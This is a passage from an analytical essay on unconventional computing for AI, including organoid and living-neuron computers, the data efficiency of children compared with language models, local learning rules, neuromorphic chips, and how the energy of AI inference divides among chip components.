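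*Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, a 2026 UC Santa Cruz paper in Cell Reports, describes a clearer case of learning from feedback. The organoids, grown from mouse rather than human stem cells, had to keep a simulated pole upright on a moving cart. The strength of the pulses sent to an organoid indicated how far the pole was leaning, and the organoid's spikes determined how hard the cart was pushed. An attempt ended when the pole fell.

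Between attempts, the software stimulated some of the organoid's neurons if its average time over the last five attempts was no better than its average over the last 20. In one condition, the software chose the neurons at random. In the other, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose them based on what had worked before. Organoids reached the team's threshold for success 4.5% of the time with random training and 46% with adaptive training.

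Both conditions used living tissue, so the gap between 4.5% and 46% measures the value of the algorithm that selected the signals. The tissue controlled the pole during each attempt, and its responses had to change for the results to improve, but the algorithm determined how to change them. Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved, sees the result as evidence that the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue, which is consistent with the algorithm directing how the tissue adapted.

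The skill didn't last, and performance was back at its starting level after 15 minutes of practice and 45 minutes of rest. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, thinks that lasting memory may require organoids with several brain regions. He also says the aim is to study the brain and its diseases, not to replace computers, and that replacing them with human organoids would raise serious ethical issues.

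*Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, October 2026) reported University of Bristol work in which human forebrain organoids processed touch signals from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy. An earlier preprint, *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Organoid Intelligence in Braille Recognition* (2025), explains that the system converted readings from a touch sensor into pulses and classified letters from the organoids' responses. One organoid averaged 61% accuracy, and combining three raised this to 83%.

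"Read" overstates what the organoids did. They responded to pulses, and conventional software learned which responses went with which letters. The system was open-loop, meaning that the organoids received no feedback about whether an answer was right. Their responses preserved much of the information in the pulses, but the experiment doesn't show that the tissue learned Braille, so there was no learned skill for it to retain.

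### Doom, and a better-controlled test

In late February 2026, Cortical Labs returned to video games with a video of neurons playing the 1993 shooter Doom (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the culture had 200,000 human neurons. Its character wandered through corridors and fired at enemies, but was clumsy and died often.

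An independent researcher, Sean Cole, paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and the combination did better than the algorithm alone. This suggests that the neurons contributed something, but not necessarily that they learned to play. Even random signals can sometimes help a learning algorithm by making it try more varied actions. A stronger test would replace the neurons' spikes with random or recorded ones and let the algorithm train for just as long. The demonstration also did not measure how long any learning in the neurons lasted.

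Zhou and colleagues' grid experiment did include controls of this kind. The team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse strength, timing and frequency on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours, and found 12 that worked consistently. The encoder and decoder stayed fixed during each test. The table shows how often the decoded action matched the smell sensor in the first and last of five short rounds. Guessing would produce a match a third of the time.

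| | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% of settings | 35% | 42% |
| Best 1%, with the decoder's regions shuffled | 32% | 29% |
| Fluid without cells | 7% | 9% |

Choosing the best settings after seeing the results inflates the scores, but it doesn't obviously explain why they rose from round to round. The team also found that good settings worked on other cultures. This is fairly convincing evidence that the neurons adapted, though what they learned was narrow. When the researchers swapped left and right in the decoder, about two-thirds of the improvement remained, so most of it came from moving forward at the right time rather than from learning which way to turn.

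The learning took place over five rounds with two-minute breaks, and Zhou and colleagues avoid calling it memory. It also depended partly on a conventional search program, which helped find the few settings that worked. With the worst settings, performance declined from round to round.

### Fifteen units together

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, which connects 15 of its CL1 computers. In a symbol-recognition test, connecting seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99% of the maximum possible. In a second test, the system guided a character across a grid to a target. WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) describes the results as the company's own preliminary figures.

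| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, a conventional learning program | 32% |
| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1s choosing moves jointly | about 70% |
| Groups of CL1s handling different parts of the task | about 80% |

Edwards (2026) reports in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* that the groups of neurons appeared to divide up the work without anyone teaching them to. But the highest grid score came after the researchers had assigned parts of the task to different groups, so that result was partly due to human design.

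The symbol result doesn't require any cooperation between neurons. If seven units were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right 96.7% of the time. If the wrong answers were also spread evenly over nine other symbols, choosing the most common answer would be right more than 99% of the time. Conventional software would get the same benefit from counting the votes of seven mediocre digital classifiers.

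The conventional program scored low, but on Zhou and colleagues' similar grid task, a deep Q-network reached about 75% with 200 times as much practice. If the advantage holds up, it may therefore be in how quickly HIVE learns rather than how well it can eventually perform. The results don't show how long the HIVE cultures kept what they learned.

Combining several units lets the rest carry on when one performs badly or stops responding. Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer, says useful systems can't depend on one culture working perfectly every time, because a culture that does well one day may do worse the next.

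### Platforms to buy or rent

Cortical Labs' CL1, introduced in 2025, houses a flat culture of human neurons, its electrodes and its life support in one box. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, and customers can also send code to CL1s over the internet. The company advertises neural systems that need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks." Doom is the only task tested so far that most people would call complex, and a conventional algorithm helped with it.

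The Swiss company FinalSpark rents access to organoids instead. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* describes units with four organoids each. Each organoid is half a millimeter wide, contains about 10,000 neurons and connects to eight electrodes. Researchers can send the neurons electrical pulses and also reward them with dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in learning. At the time, access cost $500 a month and the company had 2,000 to 3,000 organoids, which together would contain 20 to 30 million neurons. FinalSpark aims to build AI that uses 100,000 times less energy, but co-founder Fred Jordan said the challenge was still to get neurons to do what the company wanted.

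Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (March 2026) reported that Cortical Labs had opened a small biological data center in Melbourne and was building another in Singapore, but that the technology was years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing. The Singapore prototype followed in August. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a rack of 20 CL1s, built with the National University of Singapore and the data center operator DayOne. The rack contains about 16 million neurons, roughly as many as a frog's brain. Nobody had published benchmarks comparing it with ordinary servers.

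The figure of 16 million neurons assumes 800,000 per unit, which is roughly how many Scientific American says each unit can house. The team put only 200,000 on a chip for Doom and for the first stage of the grid experiment. The higher figure may come from DishBrain, whose chips started with about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human ones. If the Singapore units hold 200,000 neurons each, the rack has 4 million. Both totals count the cells that technicians added, some of which may not survive or connect.

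### What 86 billion neurons would take

At 800,000 neurons per unit, matching the human brain's 86 billion would take 107,500 CL1s.

Zhou and colleagues measured the power of 67 CL1s over two days, including the equipment that supports the cells, and found a median of 22.7 watts. IO+ gives Cortical Labs' figure of about 25 watts per unit, but 800 to 1,000 watts for a complete rack with life support. If that rack holds 20 units, each uses 40 to 50 watts. The table uses both the measured median and the 50-watt figure.

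| Neurons per unit | Units needed | Power at 22.7 W each | Power at 50 W each | Cost at $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 107,500 | 2.4 megawatts | 5.4 megawatts | $3.8 billion |
| 200,000 | 430,000 | 9.8 megawatts | 21.5 megawatts | $15 billion |

Even the lowest power figure is about 120,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Guo told Scientific American that a silicon system with computing power similar to the brain's would need at least a million times the brain's power, or 20 megawatts. By that estimate, the CL1s' power use would range from an eighth of the silicon system's to slightly more than the silicon system's. But Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power suggests silicon might need far less than 20 megawatts.

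Almost none of the CL1's power goes to the neurons. At the brain's rate of energy use per neuron, its 800,000 neurons would need about 0.2 milliwatts, less than 0.001% of what the unit draws. The rest runs the electronics and keeps the cells alive. Better engineering could therefore greatly reduce the total, for example by having many cultures share one incubator and pump. The brain's efficiency is also a poor guide to the efficiency of today's living-neuron computers.

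Matching the brain's number of neurons would not create a brain. The brain's neurons connect to each other directly, while the 107,500 CL1s would each hold a separate culture that could communicate with the others only through electrodes and conventional computers.

### Keeping the tissue alive and connected

CL1 cultures last up to about six months, and FinalSpark's organoids averaged around 100 days. Even at six months each, a system of 107,500 units would need about 590 new cultures every day. Since each culture spends 60 days maturing on its chip, the system would also need roughly 35,000 extra chips for growing replacements. Every replacement starts without the old culture's training. This loss hardly matters while skills fade within an hour, but it would matter if researchers found a way to make learning last.

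New cultures also differ from the ones they replace. Guided methods make organoids more consistent from batch to batch, but neurons don't settle evenly on a chip or form the same connections in every culture. In DishBrain, cultures that were much more active on one side than the other played no better than the controls. Zhou and colleagues had to rearrange their electrode regions after the first stage of the grid experiment because neurons covered the chip unevenly.

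Organoids also normally lack the blood vessels that supply every neuron in a brain, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surface. This works over only a few tenths of a millimeter, so the center of a larger organoid tends to die. Researchers are trying to grow vessels inside organoids or pump fluid through them. Until that works well, adding neurons mostly means adding more small organoids. Flat cultures are thin enough to avoid the problem, but they lack the brain's three-dimensional structure.

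The narrowest bottleneck is probably the connection to the computer. A CL1 chip has about 60 electrodes, or one for every 13,000 neurons if the unit is full. In the grid experiment, the best settings delivered one of three sensor readings every two to four seconds, which is less than one bit per second. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits. Sending one token to the culture at that rate would take at least 20 seconds. More electrodes and better encoding could raise the rate greatly, but electrodes alone aren't enough. DishBrain's chip had about 26,000, but it could record from only 1,024 at once, and the team could control only eight independently for stimulation.

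## Whether brain-like hardware would learn from less data

Living neurons exchange very little information with a computer, but that would matter less if they could learn from far fewer examples. People do seem to learn from much less data than AI models. Enthusiasts often credit the brain's hardware, but a conventional chip can run any learning rule that researchers can write down. A new chip could run such a rule more efficiently, but the rule would still need the same data. Living tissue might be an exception, because nobody fully knows which learning rules it follows.

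### A child's words and a model's tokens

People encounter far less language than AI models do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 30 to 40 million words as an approximate upper limit by age three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age. The table compares these figures with the training data for Pythia-160m (a small research model) and Llama 3, assuming 1.3 tokens per word.

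| Learner | Words | Multiple of a 13-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 3 | up to 40 million | 0.4 |
| Child of 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| College-age adult | 350 million | 3.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 230 billion | 2,300 |
| Llama 3 | 11.5 trillion | 115,000 |

Even after training on all that text, Pythia-160m picked the grammatical sentence from a pair only 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

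Children also get better at learning as they go. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this using vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ.

If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The fitted values of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by roughly 1,500 to 10,000. When Frank trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ stayed around 1. The data on children came from parents' reports. Part of the increase may reflect children talking more in general, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

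Frank suggests that the acceleration happens because children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and because they use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. Large language models can also pick up a new word from a few examples in a prompt, but they usually gain that ability only after far more training than a child receives.

Many researchers doubt that word counts are a fair comparison. One objection is that evolution did some of the learning in advance, but the size of the genome limits how much it could have passed on. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of the larger Llama 3 model take up 140 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't list the strengths of 10¹⁴ or more synapses. They could specify a good learning rule and a useful starting layout, both of which AI engineers would like to copy.

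Children also see, touch and move. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibers. If each fiber carried only one bit per second for 12 hours a day, a three-year-old would have received about 10¹⁴ bits through sight. At 17 bits per token, Llama 3's training text is about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the gap nearly disappears. But much of what children see is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk, so vision can't be the whole explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own comparison as only illustrative, because children also interact with the people who talk to them.

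Llama 3 also covers more subjects than a child does. It can answer questions about law, medicine and programming, which few 13-year-olds have studied. A fairer test is how much a model can learn from the amount of text a child encounters. The BabyLM challenge limits its standard entries to 100 million or 10 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Entrants can go through the text up to ten times and use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training software changed which words were hidden as training progressed.

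Children seem to learn from more than words, which probably explains some of the data gap between them and language models. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

### Learning without sending errors backward

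If the brain has a better way to learn, it probably differs from backpropagation, the backward pass of ordinary training. In backpropagation, the correction to each weight depends on all the weights between it and the output. This suits a GPU with a large shared memory but is awkward for a chip whose memory is spread across many small cores. A local learning rule instead changes each connection using signals available at or near it.

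The best-known local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). If an input spikes shortly before the neuron fires, the input may have helped cause the firing, so the connection gets stronger. If the input spikes afterward, the connection gets weaker. A simple version is

Δw = A·e^(−Δt/τ) if the input came first, and −A·e^(−Δt/τ) if the neuron fired first,

where Δt is the time between the two spikes. With A = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, an input that arrives 10 milliseconds before the neuron fires adds 0.006 to the weight. At 60 milliseconds it adds only 0.0005.

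Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) needs no labels, but it learns whatever patterns recur, whether or not they are useful for the task. *NeuroTrain*, a survey by Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), reports that a two-layer network trained this way reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, and a deeper one reached 98.4%. Both are good results, but the test is very easy. STDP has no mechanism for adjusting early layers to suit later ones, so it works well only up to about five layers. On CIFAR-10's small color images, networks trained with STDP are still much less accurate than those trained with backpropagation and surrogate gradients.

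E-prop adds an error signal. Each connection keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of whether its input recently affected the neuron. The weight then changes by

Δw = −η × L × e,

where e is the trace, L is a signal saying how the neuron's activity is affecting the error, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose an input sets the trace to 1, and the trace fades by 10% per step. After ten steps it is 0.35. If L is then 0.5, meaning the neuron is too active, and η is 0.01, the weight falls by about 0.0017.

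E-prop only carries the traces forward, so it doesn't have to store every time step as backpropagation does. It is less accurate, because it ignores how a spike affects later errors through other neurons. It also isn't fully local, since the error signal must come from elsewhere in the network.

Equilibrium propagation suits physical systems that settle into a low-energy state, like some of the oscillator circuits described earlier. The system first settles freely to give its answer. A small force then nudges the output toward the correct answer, and the system settles again. Each weight changes according to how the two settled states differ at its location.

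A single unit shows how this works. Its energy is ½(h − wx)², with input x = 1, weight w = 0.5 and a target output of 1. Without a nudge, it settles at h = 0.5. A nudge of strength 0.1 toward the target moves it to 0.545. Dividing the shift of 0.045 by 0.1 gives a correction of 0.45, while backpropagation gives exactly 0.5. Averaging the corrections from one nudge toward the target and one away from it gives 0.505, and weaker nudges bring the result closer to 0.5.

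The largest test so far, from the startup Rain AI, is *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026), which used equilibrium propagation to train a 10-layer network on the full-size ImageNet images. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. This is impressive for a method that had previously worked only on much smaller images, though both error rates are far higher than those of the best modern networks.

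The result is also evidence against any saving in data. Equilibrium propagation approximates the same corrections as backpropagation, so there is little reason to expect it to need fewer examples. In Kerjan and colleagues' smaller experiments, the learning curves had much the same shape with either method. The team ran everything on GPUs, and it is unclear whether this kind of network would run efficiently on physical hardware. Networks that have used equilibrium propagation or similar rules on real devices have been very small.

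### What learning on a chip saves

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) compares using e-prop to train a spiking network to recognize spoken keywords on SpiNNaker2 and on an Nvidia V100, a GPU from 2017. The V100 took about two hours and 419 kilojoules, while SpiNNaker2 took 500 hours and 52 kilojoules. But these energy figures count each chip's baseline power only in proportion to how much of the chip was in use, and SpiNNaker2 used just 12 of its 152 processors. With all the baseline power counted, the V100 used about 646 kilojoules and SpiNNaker2 about 525, only about 19% less. Using more of its processors would considerably improve SpiNNaker2's energy figure.

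Loihi 2 has a much stronger result on continual learning, where the goal is to learn from each example as it arrives without forgetting earlier ones. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used videos of 40 kinds of objects. A conventional network first turned each frame into 1,280 numbers. The learning program then compared them with stored examples, called prototypes, and chose the label of the closest match. On Loihi 2, it stored a new prototype whenever it made a mistake or nothing matched well.

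The team ran nearly the same algorithm on a Jetson Orin Nano, along with several others, including a statistical method called SLDA.

| | Accuracy, 1 video per object | Accuracy, 25 videos per object | Milliseconds per example | Millijoules per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 55.4% | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Jetson CPU, similar algorithm | 57.0% | 93.0% | 0.54 | 3.52 |
| Jetson GPU, similar algorithm | 57.0% | 93.0% | 1.39 | 9.15 |
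| Jetson GPU, SLDA | 54.8% | 96.2% | 2.15 | 20.17 |

Loihi 2 used 70 to 183 times less energy than the Jetson running a similar algorithm, but it learned slightly less from the same videos. SLDA learned the most from 25 videos because it also tracks how the features vary together. The chip therefore mainly affected energy use, and data efficiency depended on the algorithm.

The energy figures leave out the energy used by the network that processes each frame. When the Jetson GPU ran the similar algorithm with an efficient version of that network, the learning step used only 15% of the total dynamic energy. Loihi 2's advantage would matter more in a device that had to adapt more of its network.

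### Neurons against reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence that living neurons might need less data comes from Cortical Labs. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compared DishBrain's Pong-playing cultures with DQN, A2C and PPO, three programs that train neural networks by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards.

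The team used 174 sessions with human neurons and 110 with mouse neurons. Cultures played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each program also got 70, and the team repeated each program's training from 150 random starting points. To check that the type of input wasn't limiting the programs, the team tried three kinds: a 40-by-40-pixel image, the positions of the ball and paddle, and the ball's position in a form close to what the neurons received.

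The cultures had the longest average rallies with all three versions, and only their average rallies became significantly longer during the session, but A2C significantly increased its share of long rallies with two of the inputs. All three programs learned to play well when the team gave them 11,000 rallies with the image input.

This is reasonable evidence that the cultures started adapting sooner, although they remained poor players. The human neurons also had more room to improve, because they had fewer long rallies than the programs in the first five minutes. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, argues that making AI bigger may not be enough to match biological learning, and that it may need different algorithms or even a different physical substrate. The experiment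 can't separate the effects of algorithm and substrate, because the cultures differed from the programs in both.

Zhou and colleagues' grid experiment gave the conventional program, a DQN, a better chance by trying about 9,500 settings to tune it for learning within the cultures' limit of 150 moves. The team then compared the best cultures with the same percentage of the best DQN settings. The cultures scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN when they made all 150 moves in one go, and 1.25 times as high when they made them in five rounds with rests. The DQN needed at least four times as many rounds to match the cultures' final score.

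Whether 150 moves is the right count depends on whether one includes the search for good settings. The cultures' search took more than 4,000 hours, at least 8,000 times as long as the 150-move test, which took half an hour at most. In the first stage alone, trying each of the 1,296 combinations of settings for 30 moves on a single culture would take about 39,000 moves, and the team used several cultures.

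Searching through the DQN's 9,500 settings also took data, about 1.4 million moves if each setting got one full run. If the search were counted for both systems, neither would look data-efficient. Leaving it out makes sense only if the settings carry over to new problems, much as evolution's long search gave children a brain that can learn any language. Zhou and colleagues' settings carried over to other cell cultures, but the team hasn't shown that they work on other tasks, so for now the search should probably count.

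DQN is also a weak baseline for this task. The task has only three possible sensor readings and three moves, which gives 27 ways to assign a move to each reading. A program that kept a table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of reading and move, would probably learn much faster than a neural network. Zhou and colleagues ruled out such methods because they considered them too simple to capture complex learning. That may be a good reason to exclude them from a comparison of learning dynamics, but not from a test of which system needs the least data.

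Their DQN was also limited. It had one hidden layer of eight units and learned from each experience only once, to match the cultures' conditions. A standard DQN stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly, which is one of the main ways it makes better use of data.

More data-efficient programs also exist for harder games. Khajehnejad and colleagues mention model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict its environment and can then practice on its own predictions. EfficientZero, a 2021 program of this kind, exceeded typical human scores across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Nobody has yet tested a culture against such a program on the same task.

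Cortical Labs has since used neurons to direct a robot dog toward a target on a simple map. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes the technology as not yet particularly fast or efficient. The demonstration adds little evidence about data efficiency.

### Could a GPU learn the same way?

A learning rule specifies how connections change in response to signals. If researchers can write the rule down, a GPU can simulate it as precisely as they like, with random numbers standing in for any noise. Given the same examples, the GPU should learn about as much as the brain-like hardware. The choice of hardware would affect only the time and energy that learning took.

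The experiments above support this argument. E-prop runs on both SpiNNaker2 and a GPU, equilibrium propagation has had its best results on GPUs, and Loihi 2 learned no more per video than a Jetson. The argument is especially strong for digital neuromorphic chips, because engineers must already know a learning rule to program it into the chip.

The most practical objection is that a simulation of a learning rule may run too slowly for researchers to study the rule. In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Sara Hooker coined "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. For decades, few researchers worked on neural networks, until GPUs made it practical to train large ones.

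GPUs favor some kinds of learning over others. Hajizada and colleagues found that when a GPU learned from one example at a time, the time per example depended mostly on the overhead of starting each operation, so algorithms whose amount of arithmetic differed by a factor of about 100 took nearly the same time. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to use methods that learn from large batches, which is not how a child learns. Simulating a physical system that settles into a resting state also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to calculate how the system reaches that state for every example.

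But a slow rule can still be worthwhile if it saves enough data. A rule that needed a hundredth of the examples would use no more compute in total, even if each example took 100 times as much. A rule that reduced Llama 3's 11.5 trillion words to a child's 100 million would be worth simulating even if each word took up to 115,000 times as much compute. The hardware lottery could easily lead researchers to overlook a rule that needs half as much data. They are much less likely to overlook one with the full advantage that children seem to have, unless that advantage appears only in very large networks.

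Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power, if roughly right, also suggest that the main obstacle is that nobody knows what to simulate. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, 13 years of brain activity come to about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of what it took to train the larger Llama 3 model. At 10¹⁷, the top of the range he finds plausible, the total would be about seven times Llama's. These figures leave out memory limits and the many attempts researchers would need to find the right learning rule.

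The best argument for living tissue is that it may follow learning rules nobody has written down. Caviglia and colleagues stress that learning in the brain involves more than spike timing. Neurons also adjust how easily they fire, keep their overall activity within limits, and respond to chemicals such as dopamine, and these processes run on different timescales. Zhou and colleagues say it is still unknown exactly how cultures compute. Engineers can use all these processes in a culture without understanding them, which they can't do with a programmed chip.

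The argument is sound, but it shows only that tissue could have an advantage. A flat layer of neurons has little of the brain's structure and none of a child's years of development, so it may lack the features that make children learn so efficiently. A convincing test would move a culture to a new task without another long search, and compare it with a simple table and the most data-efficient programs available.

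Even if a culture learned faster than the standard programs, its advantage might not last. Khajehnejad and colleagues also tested a program based on active inference, a theory of how brains learn that grew out of Friston's free energy principle. It ran on an ordinary computer and learned faster than the standard programs. If researchers can work out what neurons do differently and write it as a program, a GPU could run it, and the cultures would have been more useful as experiments than as computers.

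## How much of a chip's gain reaches the cost of AI

If new hardware mainly reduces the energy AI uses rather than the data it needs, its value depends on how much of an AI system's total energy it saves. A chip that makes one operation 100 times more efficient improves the whole system's efficiency by less than that, because everything else uses as much energy as before. The new hardware also has to compete with digital AI, which is quickly getting cheaper.

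### The part that stays the same

Let f be the share of a system's energy that a new device improves, and g the factor by which it improves that share. The rest, 1 − f, stays the same, while the improved share shrinks to f/g. The gain for the whole system is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/g).

Engineers call the same formula Amdahl's law when they apply it to speed. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60% of a system's energy and a new device does it 100 times more efficiently. The system then uses 0.4 + 0.006 = 0.406 of the original energy, about a 2.5-fold gain. If matrix multiplication takes 90%, the gain is about ninefold.

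| Share improved (f) | Gain if g = 10 | Gain if g = 100 | Gain if g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Once a device is 100 times more efficient, making it 1,000 times more efficient hardly helps unless it handles nearly all of the work. Living neurons are an extreme case. They use less than 0.001% of a CL1's power, so making them more efficient would save almost nothing.

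### Where the energy goes

The most complete measurements come from Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the power used by the machines that run its Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 58% of that energy, the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines 25%, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand 10%, and cooling and other overhead 8%.

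By the formula, AI chips that used no energy would make the whole system only 2.4 times more efficient. Some of the cooling and idle energy would disappear too, but the gain would still be less than fourfold unless the new chips also needed less help from ordinary processors. The figures exclude the energy used by the data center's network, which the team estimated to be negligible for a text prompt.

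Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, looked inside the AI chip's share. They measured the energy needed to write each token on two recent Nvidia processors and fitted a formula to the results. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on the GH200 processor, it is

joules per token = 0.012 + 0.119 × W/B + 0.180 × K + 140 × t.

W is the size of the weights in gigabytes, B is the number of users, K is the size of each user's key-value cache in gigabytes, and t is the number of seconds the chip takes per token, counting all users' tokens together. The formula predicted the average energy of new runs to within 2.2%.

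With 12 users and about 6,000 tokens of conversation each, the model used 0.323 joules per token. The formula attributes about 44% of this to the weights, 20% to the cache and 33% to the time term, which covers power the chip draws regardless of how much data it moves. These shares are statistical estimates, since no meter can measure them separately. At around 27 users, the weights and the cache would contribute equally.

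Researchers disagree about these shares. According to *SweetSpot* (2026), moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. In Vartziotis and colleagues' model of a 32-billion-weight system, arithmetic takes the most energy for short answers, and fetching weights takes almost none. Part of the disagreement is probably about how to classify the power a chip draws while it waits for data. In the system modeled in *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), memory draws at most 33% of the power while the AI generates text, because the processor keeps drawing power as it waits.

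GPUs also wait for the host processor, not just for memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) tested Nvidia's H200 with a common software setting. When producing answers of about 1,000 tokens, the GPU was running a program less than half of the time and spent the rest waiting for the host processor to start the next operation. Better software could reduce that waiting without a new chip.

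The balance changes again for AI agents, which reread long histories. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each token it wrote, the agent reread about 260 tokens from its cache. The team couldn't measure Anthropic's hardware, so it used a model to estimate that this rereading took about 90% of the computers' energy. That estimate is toward the high end of the plausible range, and using an H100's normal energy for reading memory instead would lower the share to around 70%.

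The power used for communication between chips is harder to isolate. When Niu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on two GPUs instead of one, the coefficient for time rose from 140 watts to 314, about 35 watts more than double. The links between the GPUs may account for some of that extra power, but they weren't measured separately.

### What each alternative would change

| Use of energy | What could reduce it |
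|---|---|
| Fetching weights | Analog arrays, or digital on-chip memory, that can hold the whole model |
| Arithmetic | Analog arrays, and spiking chips if few neurons fire |
| Rereading the cache | Gain cells, or models with a small fixed memory |
| Communication between chips | None of the alternatives; chips that hold few weights need more of it |
| Ordinary processors and idle machines | None of the alternatives directly |
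| Cooling | Falls roughly in line with the other uses |

Oscillator circuits and living neurons don't fit this table because they would replace the model rather than speed up part of it. The part they don't improve is the equipment around them, such as Un-0's decoder or the CL1's life support.

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a new analog chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron, which bonds a logic chip to stacked flash memory of the general kind used in solid-state drives. It achieves 4.2 TOPS per watt, or about 0.48 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, and doesn't have to fetch weights. The table works through an example in which such arrays store all the weights of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 while an H100 still handles the cache. It uses the earlier H100 figures for memory access and arithmetic.

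| Users | Tokens per conversation | H100 alone, joules per token | With analog weights, joules per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 13.3 | 0.155 | 86 |
| 64 | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.155 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 17.2 | 4.05 | 4.2 |
| 64 | 128,000 | 4.3 | 4.05 | 1.06 |

The analog chip is equally efficient in every row, but the gain ranges from 86-fold to almost nothing. Llama 3 has a large cache by current standards, and a model with a smaller one would benefit more. Sixty-four of the longer conversations would need about 2.8 terabytes of cache, so an operator would have to spread them over dozens of GPUs. The table leaves out the energy used by communication, ordinary processors and cooling, which would reduce the gain further.

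Designers are therefore trying to improve attention as well. *ROMER* (2026) describes storing the key-value cache in analog arrays, though the cache is rewritten often and phase-change and resistive cells are poorly suited to that. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) proposes a system that stores less data and uses light to regenerate the keys and values when the model needs them. For one user and 32,000 tokens, the system's modeled energy for attention is 37% to 43% lower than the energy measured on three Nvidia GPUs, a gain of at most 1.75 times. Converters and receiver amplifiers account for 67% of that modeled energy.

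### Room for every weight

A digital chip can reuse the same multipliers for each layer, loading that layer's weights from dense, separate memory. An analog chip that holds the whole model needs at least one cell per weight, and often two or four, plus converters to read the cells.

According to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), programmable chips of this kind hold fewer than 100 million weights, compared with about a trillion in a frontier model, so one such model would need more than 10,000 chips. Narayanan and colleagues list how many weights several recent designs fit per square millimeter, counting the area of the supporting circuits. The table converts their figures into the area needed for whole models.

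| Design | Weights per mm² | Area for 70 billion | Area for 400 billion | Area for 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive memory, 2025 | 4,000 | 17.5 m² | 100 m² | 250 m² |
| Phase-change memory, 2023 | 68,000 | 1.0 m² | 5.9 m² | 15 m² |
| Ordinary flash, 2022 | 420,000 | 0.17 m² | 0.95 m² | 2.4 m² |
| Stacked flash, 2026 | 5 million | 0.014 m² | 0.08 m² | 0.2 m² |

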